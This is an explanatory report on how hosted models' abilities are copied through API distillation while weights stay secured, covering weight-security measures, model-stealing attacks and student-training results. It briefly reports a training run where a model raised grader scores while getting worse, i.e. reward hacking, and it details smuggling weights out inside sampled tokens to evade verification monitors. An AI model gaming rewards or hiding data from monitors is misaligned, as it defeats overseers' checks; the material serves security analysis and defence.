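# How a model's abilities can be copied abroad through its API while its weights stay secure

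## What a customer of a hosted model receives and what stays in the datacenter

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest AI models without handing the models over. A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. Helen Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called such files the crown jewels of the companies that make them. The file stays in a datacenter, and customers send requests to the model over the internet and pay for the answers.

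The model's answers leave the datacenter, so another developer can collect them and train a different model on them, a technique known as *distillation*. Developers routinely distill their own models, and US companies and the US government have accused Chinese developers of distilling rivals' models on a large scale. How much of a model's ability can be copied abroad this way depends first on what its answers contain.

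### One request, there and back

Suppose a company's software asks a hosted model to repair a faulty program. The software sends the request to the *provider*, the company that hosts the model and sells access to it. The request goes through the provider's *API* (application programming interface), which lets other people's software use the model. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such API, a request names the model and includes the conversation so far as a list of messages: the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the model's earlier replies. Some models also accept images, audio and files.

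At the datacenter, the provider's software splits the text into *tokens*, which average about three quarters of an English word. Models read and write in tokens, and providers charge by the token. The software runs the tokens through the model's weights to compute a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then uses a formula to turn the scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks one token, usually by a random draw from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the weights again. To write a 500-token answer, the model therefore produces 500 full tables of probabilities, but the customer normally sees only the token picked from each.

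Before answering, many models write a *reasoning trace* in which they try approaches and check results. OpenAI says its reasoning models may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. The customer pays for them at the output rate and can see how many there were, but cannot read them.

The customer receives either text or a tool call, which consists of a function's name and the arguments the customer's software should run it with. Tool calls allow a hosted model to edit files on a machine it can't access directly. A request and its answer together are called an *exchange*.

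The customer receives at most a readable summary of the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for its customers, Claude models never return the raw trace; a second model writes the summary, and most recent Claude models send no summary by default. Anthropic does send the customer's computer an encrypted copy of the full trace. The customer's software returns it unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic decrypts it so that the model can continue from where it stopped. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It discards the encrypted reasoning if the conversation moves to another organisation, another model family or a less capable model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

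Providers have sometimes sold customers a small part of the probability table along with the text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, explains how to request the probability of each token in an answer and of up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. That is a small fraction of a vocabulary that commonly has a hundred thousand tokens or more, and customers may now be getting less. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that requests for the alternatives failed or returned empty results on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These are only customers' reports, and OpenAI may have had reasons other than secrecy for any change.

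The weights stay in the datacenter, as do the full probability tables and the *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes a text. None of this applies to an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People who run OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, can read its raw reasoning, which the company's hosted models do not offer, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

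### Distillation in the strict sense and the loose one

The text a customer receives is valuable even without the weights because developers can train another model on it. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they then give it *demonstrations*, each a request paired with a good answer, and adjust the weights so that the model learns to produce such answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores its attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Good demonstrations are expensive if people have to write them, but an exchange with a strong model can serve as one without anyone having to write the answer.

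Distillation means training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. The term comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by the Google researchers Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, but the idea is older. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with pioneering it. *Distilling Model Knowledge*, a thesis from the same year, lists "model compression" and "mimicking models" among distillation's other names.

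Hinton and colleagues worked with models that sort inputs into classes, and their procedure used much more than the teacher's answer. A picture of a BMW, in their example, has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of passing for a carrot. The label "BMW" contains none of this. So they trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which they called soft targets. Some of those probabilities are so close to zero that they would hardly influence the training, and the researchers got round this by flattening the distribution first. If the teacher gives class $i$ the score $z_i$, the probability of that class is

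$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Take invented scores of 10 for BMW, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At $T = 5$ they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and a student trained at that same temperature has something to learn from all three.

Distillation worked well on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets, the probabilities that network assigned to each possible digit. The researchers then removed every 3 from the examples they used for the transfer. After they corrected a single number in the smaller network, its built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.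 It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network had assigned to other digits. An ability can evidently pass through outputs even where the collected examples do not cover it, at least when the smaller network gets the full set of probabilities.

A customer of a hosted model does not receive the full table of next-token probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the technical sense is therefore impossible through an API. He would rather use the term "synthetic data" for what people now call distillation, which is collecting a stronger model's answers and training another model to predict them. Toner describes current practice in much the same way. Three US agencies did not make this distinction in a 2026 announcement,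 reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, which applies the older term "knowledge distillation" to training on another model's outputs in general.

One can write the difference down. Let $p_i$ be the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's. Strict distillation, at temperature 1, minimises

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

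which involves every token in the vocabulary. A buyer of text sees only the token $k$ that the teacher happened to draw, and minimises $-\log q_k$. Averaged over endlessly many draws the two come to the same thing. But a token with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in a million draws, and the buyer pays for every one of them. (The five alternatives that OpenAI's older interface returned would put a buyer somewhere in between.)

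A customer can collect a very large amount of training data from a hosted model's answers. An answer of a thousand tokens provides a thousand training targets, all chosen by a stronger model. Lambert puts the supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 at 20 billion tokens and says a developer could build a similar set from model answers. Purchased answers are less useful for reinforcement learning, because the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's text. Generating those attempts uses most of the compute, according to Lambert. The stronger model can still supply the tasks or the scores.

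A simple enough model can be copied completely from its answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues first showed this on paid prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They copied models they had set up themselves at Amazon and BigML, using between 650 and 4,013 queries per model, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They used the precise confidence values that came with each answer. For a logistic regression with $d$ inputs, each query gives one equation, so $d + 1$ queries are enough to solve for all $d + 1$ unknown parameters.

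Distillation from a large language model is a much looser kind of copying and, as Toner told the Senate, cannot be used to steal a model wholesale. The student's developer still needs its own model, chips and training process, but it can use the collected answers to speed up or skip parts of the work.

### Whose teacher, and on what terms

Distillation can be legitimate or illegitimate, depending on who owns the teacher model and what the owner has agreed to.

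The most common case is a developer distilling its own model. Toner gives the example of Google, which makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The developer can use everything that a customer never sees. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, mentions training the student directly on the teacher's activations. The student also doesn't have to remain weaker than its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus. He attributes much of that to good distillation from internal versions of Opus, though he is working from memory and from outside the company.

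An outsider can also distil with permission. The clearest form is a permissive licence on an open-weight model, which the Frontier Model Forum counts as authorised distillation, along with a company's use of its own models. The Forum also says that developers may authorise distillation to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences. Providers of hosted models often tolerate distillation without explicitly permitting it. Academics commonly train small models on the answers of commercial ones, and according to Toner the field largely accepts this as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. Providers' terms have for years forbidden distillation for "competitive purposes", and Lambert remembers academics and open-model builders in the United States worrying about that clause in 2022 and 2023. The worry died down in 2024, and he knows of no action against any of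 the smaller builders.

A competitor may also collect a model's answers in violation of the terms of sale, which the Forum calls adversarial distillation. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The counts and the attribution are Anthropic's own, and it is an interested party. Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each classed such collection as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contract violation.

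Unlike most contract violations, this one has drawn the attention of intelligence agencies. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). TechRadar reports that the State Department has asked its diplomats to raise the subject with foreign counterparts. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously.

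The governments are interested because API access can make up for a shortage of chips. US export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, which limits how much they can train and how much training data they can generate with their own models. API providers sell answers by the request and do the computing on their own chips. Lambert writes in Interconnects that buying from an API is one of the few ways for a developer with more money than chips to get what amounts to more computing power, and that getting "banned" API access is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. He adds that the same reasoning applies to anyone short of hardware. His colleagues had no cluster large enough to generate the data for Olmo 3, so they used millions of processor hours on a US government supercomputer, along with donated cloud credits.

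Anthropic, which has consistently supported the export controls, argues that distillation undermines them by letting foreign developers close the lead that the controls are meant to preserve. It adds that outsiders who do not know about the distillation wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as evidence that the controls do not work. How far either claim holds depends on how much of that progress comes from distillation, which Anthropic's count of exchanges cannot establish. Its further claim that distilling at scale also takes advanced chips is easier to accept, because the student model still has to be trained on whatever chips its developer has bought. Purchased answers therefore stretch a limited supply of chips but do not remove the need for them.

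## Why securing the weights does not secure the behaviour

A model's weights and its behaviour are separate assets. The company can lock up the weights because no customer needs the file, but it earns its money by letting people see the behaviour, which is how the model responds to requests. Most of what developers call model security protects the weights.

### How developers protect the file

Much of the vocabulary of weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. It concentrates on the weights because they are the product of all the expensive computing, data and improvements in training methods that go into a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

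According to RAND, someone who steals a model's weights needs only the chips to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and its architecture, which they might work out from the weights. They can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

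The report covers 38 distinct ways to get at the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also grades defences on five levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises. A company at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates or insiders. A company at level 5 could plausibly stop even the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions. Nobody has settled what level 5 requires in practice, though *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first revision of a standard for it.

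When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls around its model weights. Two people had to authorise access to the weights, staff computers ran only approved software, and changes to systems went through stricter review. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, so it was not claiming to be safe from a determined intelligence service.

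Isolating the weights also helps. RAND points out that most people who work with a model never need to read out its full weights, so a company can give them an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but predicts that companies will increasingly confine them to datacenters. Even there, a company cannot isolate a commercial model completely, because customers have to reach it over the internet.

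### A cap on outgoing data

Stealing a model's weights means moving a very large file out of the datacenter, which a company can slow down. Anthropic has introduced what it calls preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights, and security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

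If outgoing data were limited to 10 gigabytes a day, to take an invented figure, stealing a one-terabyte file would take 100 days. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks and give a security team time to step in, and thefts that take months or years. The limit doesn't have to be perfect, because the model may no longer be worth having by the end of a theft that slow.

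A cap on outgoing data works best on machines that rarely need to send much. The servers that answer customers send data out all day, often hundreds of gigabytes, and the company cannot cap this traffic below the volume of answers its customers pay for.

Stealing a model's weights and copying its abilities through its API can involve similar amounts of data. For example, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one or two bytes each, take up 1 to 2 terabytes. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's allegation would contain about 150 to 400 billion tokens of answers, assuming roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At about four bytes of text per token, a rival developer that collected those answers would have 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes of data.

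But a monitor that checks for one large transfer will not detect the copying, because the answers leave as millions of separate replies, each one paid for and individually normal. A reply of the assumed length is about 40 to 100 kilobytes of text. The entire collection averages 25 to 67 megabytes for each of the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic says were involved. If the collecting took three months, it would add 7 to 18 gigabytes a day, less than 2% of the traffic of a provider that sends out a terabyte a day.

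The buyer can also stop collecting answers early and train on a smaller set, whereas half a weights file is nearly useless because the model's computation runs through all its layers. Lambert put Olmo 3's demonstrations at 20 billion tokens, which would fit into about 80 gigabytes.

RAND lists the misuse of legitimate APIs among the problems that matter but fall outside its focus, and it never claimed that its measures would deal with this.

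### Weights hidden inside answers

A model's answers matter for weight security in one way, because a thief who has broken into the datacenter could use them to smuggle the weights out. Rinberg and colleagues studied an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model. The attacker could choose some tokens deliberately instead of at random, so that the answers still read normally but carry pieces of the weights to an accomplice outside.

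Their defence relies on the fact that a computer's random draws are reproducible, because a formula generates them from a starting number called the *seed*. The provider records every request, answer and seed. A separate, better protected server picks some of the records at random, runs a trusted copy of the model on them with the same seeds, and compares its tokens with those that were sent out. The server can process a whole answer in one pass, which takes less computing than writing it did. It also needs to check only a sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

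The tokens will not always match, even if nobody has interfered. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and where two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can decide which one wins. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to hide in that noise. Let $A_t$ be the set of tokens that the checking server would accept at position $t$. An answer can then carry at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

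hidden bits. A position with one acceptable token contributes nothing, and a position with two contributes one bit. In a simplified version that the researchers use for some of their estimates, about 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one. A 500-token answer then has room for about 10 hidden bits. If the server accepted any token at all, there would be room for about 8,000.

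The researchers tested the check on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. On the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, an undetected attacker could send out less than 0.5% as much information with the check as without it. They calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a system that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This assumes that the checking server is honest, that the logs are complete, and that the attacker has no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of the replies.

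Outputs from commercial services may also vary more than those from a laboratory setup, which gives an attacker more leeway. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of the points where they could have. The rate was 0.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model on the researchers' own machines.

Attacks have proved hard to tell from noise. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that a simple alarm built on the 2025 classifier went off on nearly all innocent traffic and missed one kind of attack entirely. The paper presents an improved method, yet still concludes that verification can limit this channel but not close it, because a server has to produce responses.

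None of this stops distillation, however well the check works. The check flags answers that the model would not have produced by itself, so it passes the model's normal answers, which are what a distiller wants. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend blocking any message leaving the server that doesn't match an outside request, but a distiller has requested every answer. They write that defending against distillation takes "an entirely different set of defenses", and they suggest measures aimed at customers rather than intruders, such as limits on how much each user may ask.

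### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models in 2024

A customer can sometimes work out some or all of a model's weights from its answers. Tramèr and colleagues did this with very simple models in 2016. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did it with one layer of a commercial language model.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in API charges. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The paper also gave the first confirmation from outside OpenAI of each model's width, which is how many numbers it passes from layer to layer (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage).

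The researchers extracted only the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost under $2,000 in queries for one version of the model and about $8,000 for another. OpenAI had given permission for the work and confirmed the widths, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

The attack depended on API options that let customers see token probabilities and adjust them. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to make the attack harder or more expensive. The researchers had suggested several defences, including blocking requests that used both options, and noted that legitimate users would lose some functions too.

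The attack recovered only a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, the corresponding layer has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past that layer and no immediate practical consequence of knowing it. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a later theoretical paper, classes their result as theft of "isolated components", along with work that recovered a model's prompts or its method for choosing tokens.

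Carlini and colleagues left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than distillation does. Judging by their findings, distillation seems by far the greater threat, because a competitor can train a model on a collection of good answers but can do very little with one layer of someone else's model.

### What a copier gets without the parameters

Even for that one layer, the researchers could not determine the exact weights, because different weights can give exactly the same answers. The layer multiplies a list of internal numbers $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the scores. Take another matrix $G$ that can be undone, such as a rotation. Then

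$$W h = (W G)(G^{-1} h)$$

so a model that has $WG$ as its last layer, and whose earlier layers deliver $G^{-1}h$ in place of $h$, would give the same score to every token. There are infinitely many such matrices, and the answers alone cannot tell anyone which one the developer has. A simpler example is to change the order of the units inside a layer and move their connections with them. No answer changes, and a layer of only ten units already has 3,628,800 possible orders.

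A copy can be useful without matching the original exactly. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between *fidelity*, which means that the copy agrees with the original on every input, and *accuracy*, which means that it performs as well as the original on a particular kind of task. Their attack aimed for fidelity, but a company that wants to sell a good programming assistant only needs accuracy at programming. Its model can have a different design and a different number of parameters from the original. The student network that Hinton and colleagues trained on digits performed almost as well as its teacher, despite being smaller.

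The mathematics shows only that a copier does not need the original weights. An accurate copy may still be hard to make, and one has to measure how closely a student model matches its teacher for a given number of answers.

A distiller gets less than a thief would. The stolen weights contain everything the model can do, including abilities nobody has yet thought to test. A distiller mainly gets the abilities that the requests drew out, so a student trained only on programming answers is unlikely to learn the teacher's Korean. Hinton's student did learn to recognise a digit that was missing from its examples, but it was trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

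The student will also behave differently from the teacher on some inputs, and a distiller can only find out where by buying more of the teacher's answers. These differences matter less to a company that wants a competitive product than to someone who needs to know exactly how the teacher would respond, for instance to find requests that get past its safeguards.

Someone who stole the teacher model's weights could run it on their own chips for as long as they liked, train it further or remove its safeguards. A distiller can do these things only to the student, the model they trained on the teacher's outputs, and can query the teacher only until the provider closes their account.

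The distiller also doesn't get the methods that produced the teacher. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats these methods as worth protecting in their own right. They are spread across source code, documents and people's heads, and some of them can leak in a short conversation. A company that has copied a model's answers still has to work out for itself how to build the next model, or keep buying answers from whoever builds it.

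## What a student model learns from collected answers

A distiller takes a student model that can already read and write and trains it on a collection of requests and a teacher model's answers. This makes the student more like the teacher, but the resemblance can be superficial. In 2023, researchers found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers had mostly learned to imitate its style. By 2025, student models trained on a teacher's written reasoning were solving competition mathematics problems almost as well as the teacher.

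### The training step

The training software gives the student a request and the start of the teacher's answer, and the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability of the token the teacher actually wrote, and does the same for every other token in the answer. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it tries to reduce the *loss*

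$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the student's probability for the next token, given the request and the answer so far. A token to which the student gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. One that it thought 50% likely adds 0.69, and one that it thought 1% likely adds 4.6.

The teacher draws its answers at random from its own probabilities, $p$. The student's probabilities for the successive tokens multiply to $q(y \mid x)$, its probability for the whole answer, so the average loss over all the answers the teacher might give is

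$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the teacher}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and the student cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. The student can therefore lower its average loss only by bringing its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

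Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three possible next tokens, and the student assigns them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The student's average loss is 0.887, of which 0.802 is the teacher's entropy. Training can remove only the remaining 0.085.

Someone with access to the teacher's full probabilities would see the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at once. A buyer of text sees one token. If the buyer repeated the request until the teacher had drawn 100 tokens at this position, the estimate of the 0.7 would have a standard error of

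$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

so an estimate of 0.62 or 0.78 would not be unusual. Cutting the error to 0.01 would take 2,100 draws.

Distillers rarely need to send the same request many times. The teacher uses the same weights for every request, so the student can learn a habit, such as checking a result before stating it, from thousands of different answers that each show it once. The teacher's random word choices largely average out across those answers.

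During training, the student always continues from the teacher's text. After training, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, and the teacher's answers may contain few examples of how to recover from them. This weakness remains however many answers the distiller buys.

### Four uses of an exchange

The simplest way to use an exchange is to train the student to imitate the answer. The student learns to follow instructions and structure a reply. It also learns some of the facts about a subject if the distiller collects enough answers on it.

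A teacher's written reasoning also shows the student how the answer was reached. If the answer to a hard mathematics problem is 204, training on the bare answer only makes "204" more likely after that particular question, which the student can achieve by memorising the answer. A reasoning trace divides the problem into steps, many of which recur in other problems, and shows the teacher checking its work and giving up on approaches that fail. An ordinary answer often includes some explanation but leaves out the failed approaches. Reasoning traces are long. In the data behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer's report on its first major reasoning model, mathematics examples averaged 6,094 tokens, compared with 1,420 for general requests. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to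 train on.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. The developer uses these grades as scores in reinforcement learning, so the student copies none of the teacher's text. Grades are most useful for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result, but a student can easily learn to raise its scores without improving. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had one of its own models compare pairs of answers, and used 66,000 comparisons to train a scoring model. In one run, the scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems. DeepSeek then restricted these scores to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage. Lambert calls model graders "messy" and doubts that Chinese developers could afford to use the strongest hosted models as graders throughout reinforcement learning.

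Finally, the teacher can supply new tasks, or a way to check answers to them. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from programming contests whose official tests were not public. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, an older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated candidate tests. The developers discarded the tests that correct solutions failed, then chose those that wrong solutions failed. Such tasks contain no solution to imitate, so the teacher does not need to be able to solve them, and a student that practises on them could become better than the teacher. Lambert says that finding the requests is now often the hardest part of building a training set, especially requests that come with an environment where a model can later practise.

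### Why the student has to practise

In reinforcement learning the student has to make its own attempts, because training works by changing how often it repeats them. DeepSeek's method, described in *DeepSeek-R1*, has the model attempt each question 16 times. Each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the software computes its *advantage*, which is how much better it did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

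Suppose a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from the question. To save effort, the developers of Olmo 3 therefore discarded questions that the model already answered correctly too often, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into the model.

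Another model's solutions do not fit into this procedure. The update compares how likely the student is to write an attempt now with how likely it was when the attempt was generated, and the student never generated the teacher's solution. The teacher's solution also would not show which of the student's habits cause errors, so training could not weaken them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* found that generating the model's own attempts took most of the time and energy in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

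Collected answers can still make the practice productive. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If demonstrations raise its success rate to one in 10, that chance rises to 81%, so most groups of attempts will contain a success to learn from. Lambert says this is the main role of distillation today, to give a model some initial reasoning behaviour before reinforcement learning begins. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as a kind of physics problem on which US models are far ahead. After that comes a long process of generating more data, filtering it and practising. He believes distillation contributes less than it used to because this later process now contributes more of a model's final performance.

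A strong enough model can learn without demonstrations. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its model, by reinforcement learning alone, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same approach failed on two much smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that their answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves, but became no more accurate.

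In a hybrid method, *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token, which gives the student detailed correction on its own mistakes. Because it requires those probabilities, the method is better suited to developers who hold the teacher's weights than to customers who buy text. Lambert says developers increasingly rely on a version with several teachers.

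### The 2023 imitation experiments

In early attempts to copy ChatGPT, several groups trained small open models on its answers and reported that the results were nearly as good as the original. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using three student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of training data.

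Most of the data required no requests to ChatGPT, because users had already posted so many of its answers online. The broad dataset contained about 50,000 shared conversations, 27,000 answers from a published research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers. A narrow dataset contained 6,000 trivia questions and answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the style of a test called Natural Questions. The student models trained only on ChatGPT's side of the conversations.

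About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 new requests without knowing which model had written them. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving, imitating ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks did not improve the original open models and sometimes made them worse.

| Training data | Natural Questions score, 7B student | Natural Questions score, 13B student |
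|---|---:|---:|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted trivia | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

The students learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before training on ChatGPT's answers, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same request agreed in this respect 83% of the time, so the student had almost no room left to improve. It also sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, even when it was wrong. The students produced less toxic text as well, because they had learned to decline certain requests as ChatGPT does.

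The targeted data worked much better. With 6,000 examples, the 13-billion-parameter student gained 7 of the 11 points that had separated it from ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one ability was far more feasible than copying all of them, and that a better starting model helped more than additional answers. They tested only imitation, but noted that using the teacher's answers to support reinforcement learning might work better.

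### Students trained on reasoning traces

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 along with six smaller models trained on its output. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the training set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Roughly three quarters were mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. The students were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, trained with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning afterwards.

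DeepSeek tested them on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students; on MATH-500, a larger and easier set of competition problems; and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student, 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
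| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama student, 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (for comparison) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept 91% of its teacher's AIME score, and the smallest student kept 36%. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, so size is not the only difference. The smallest student still shows how narrow a distilled ability can be. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but 16 points lower on GPQA, which also requires some knowledge of science. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score 25%.

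DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 reinforcement learning steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, without a teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, while a student of the same size trained on R1's traces scored 72.6%. The student also scored higher on GPQA, 62.1% to 55.0%. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation works better for small models and takes less computation, but that surpassing the best existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

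These students learned from text. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says in a note that the students had access to the teacher's token probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples. The results are therefore relevant to someone who can buy only text, although DeepSeek owned the teacher and had all of its raw reasoning.

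### How few examples are enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by fine-tuning it on just 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mainly in mathematics and science, and obtained a reasoning trace and an answer for each from a Google Gemini model. They then removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and sampled the final 1,000 from the rest across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

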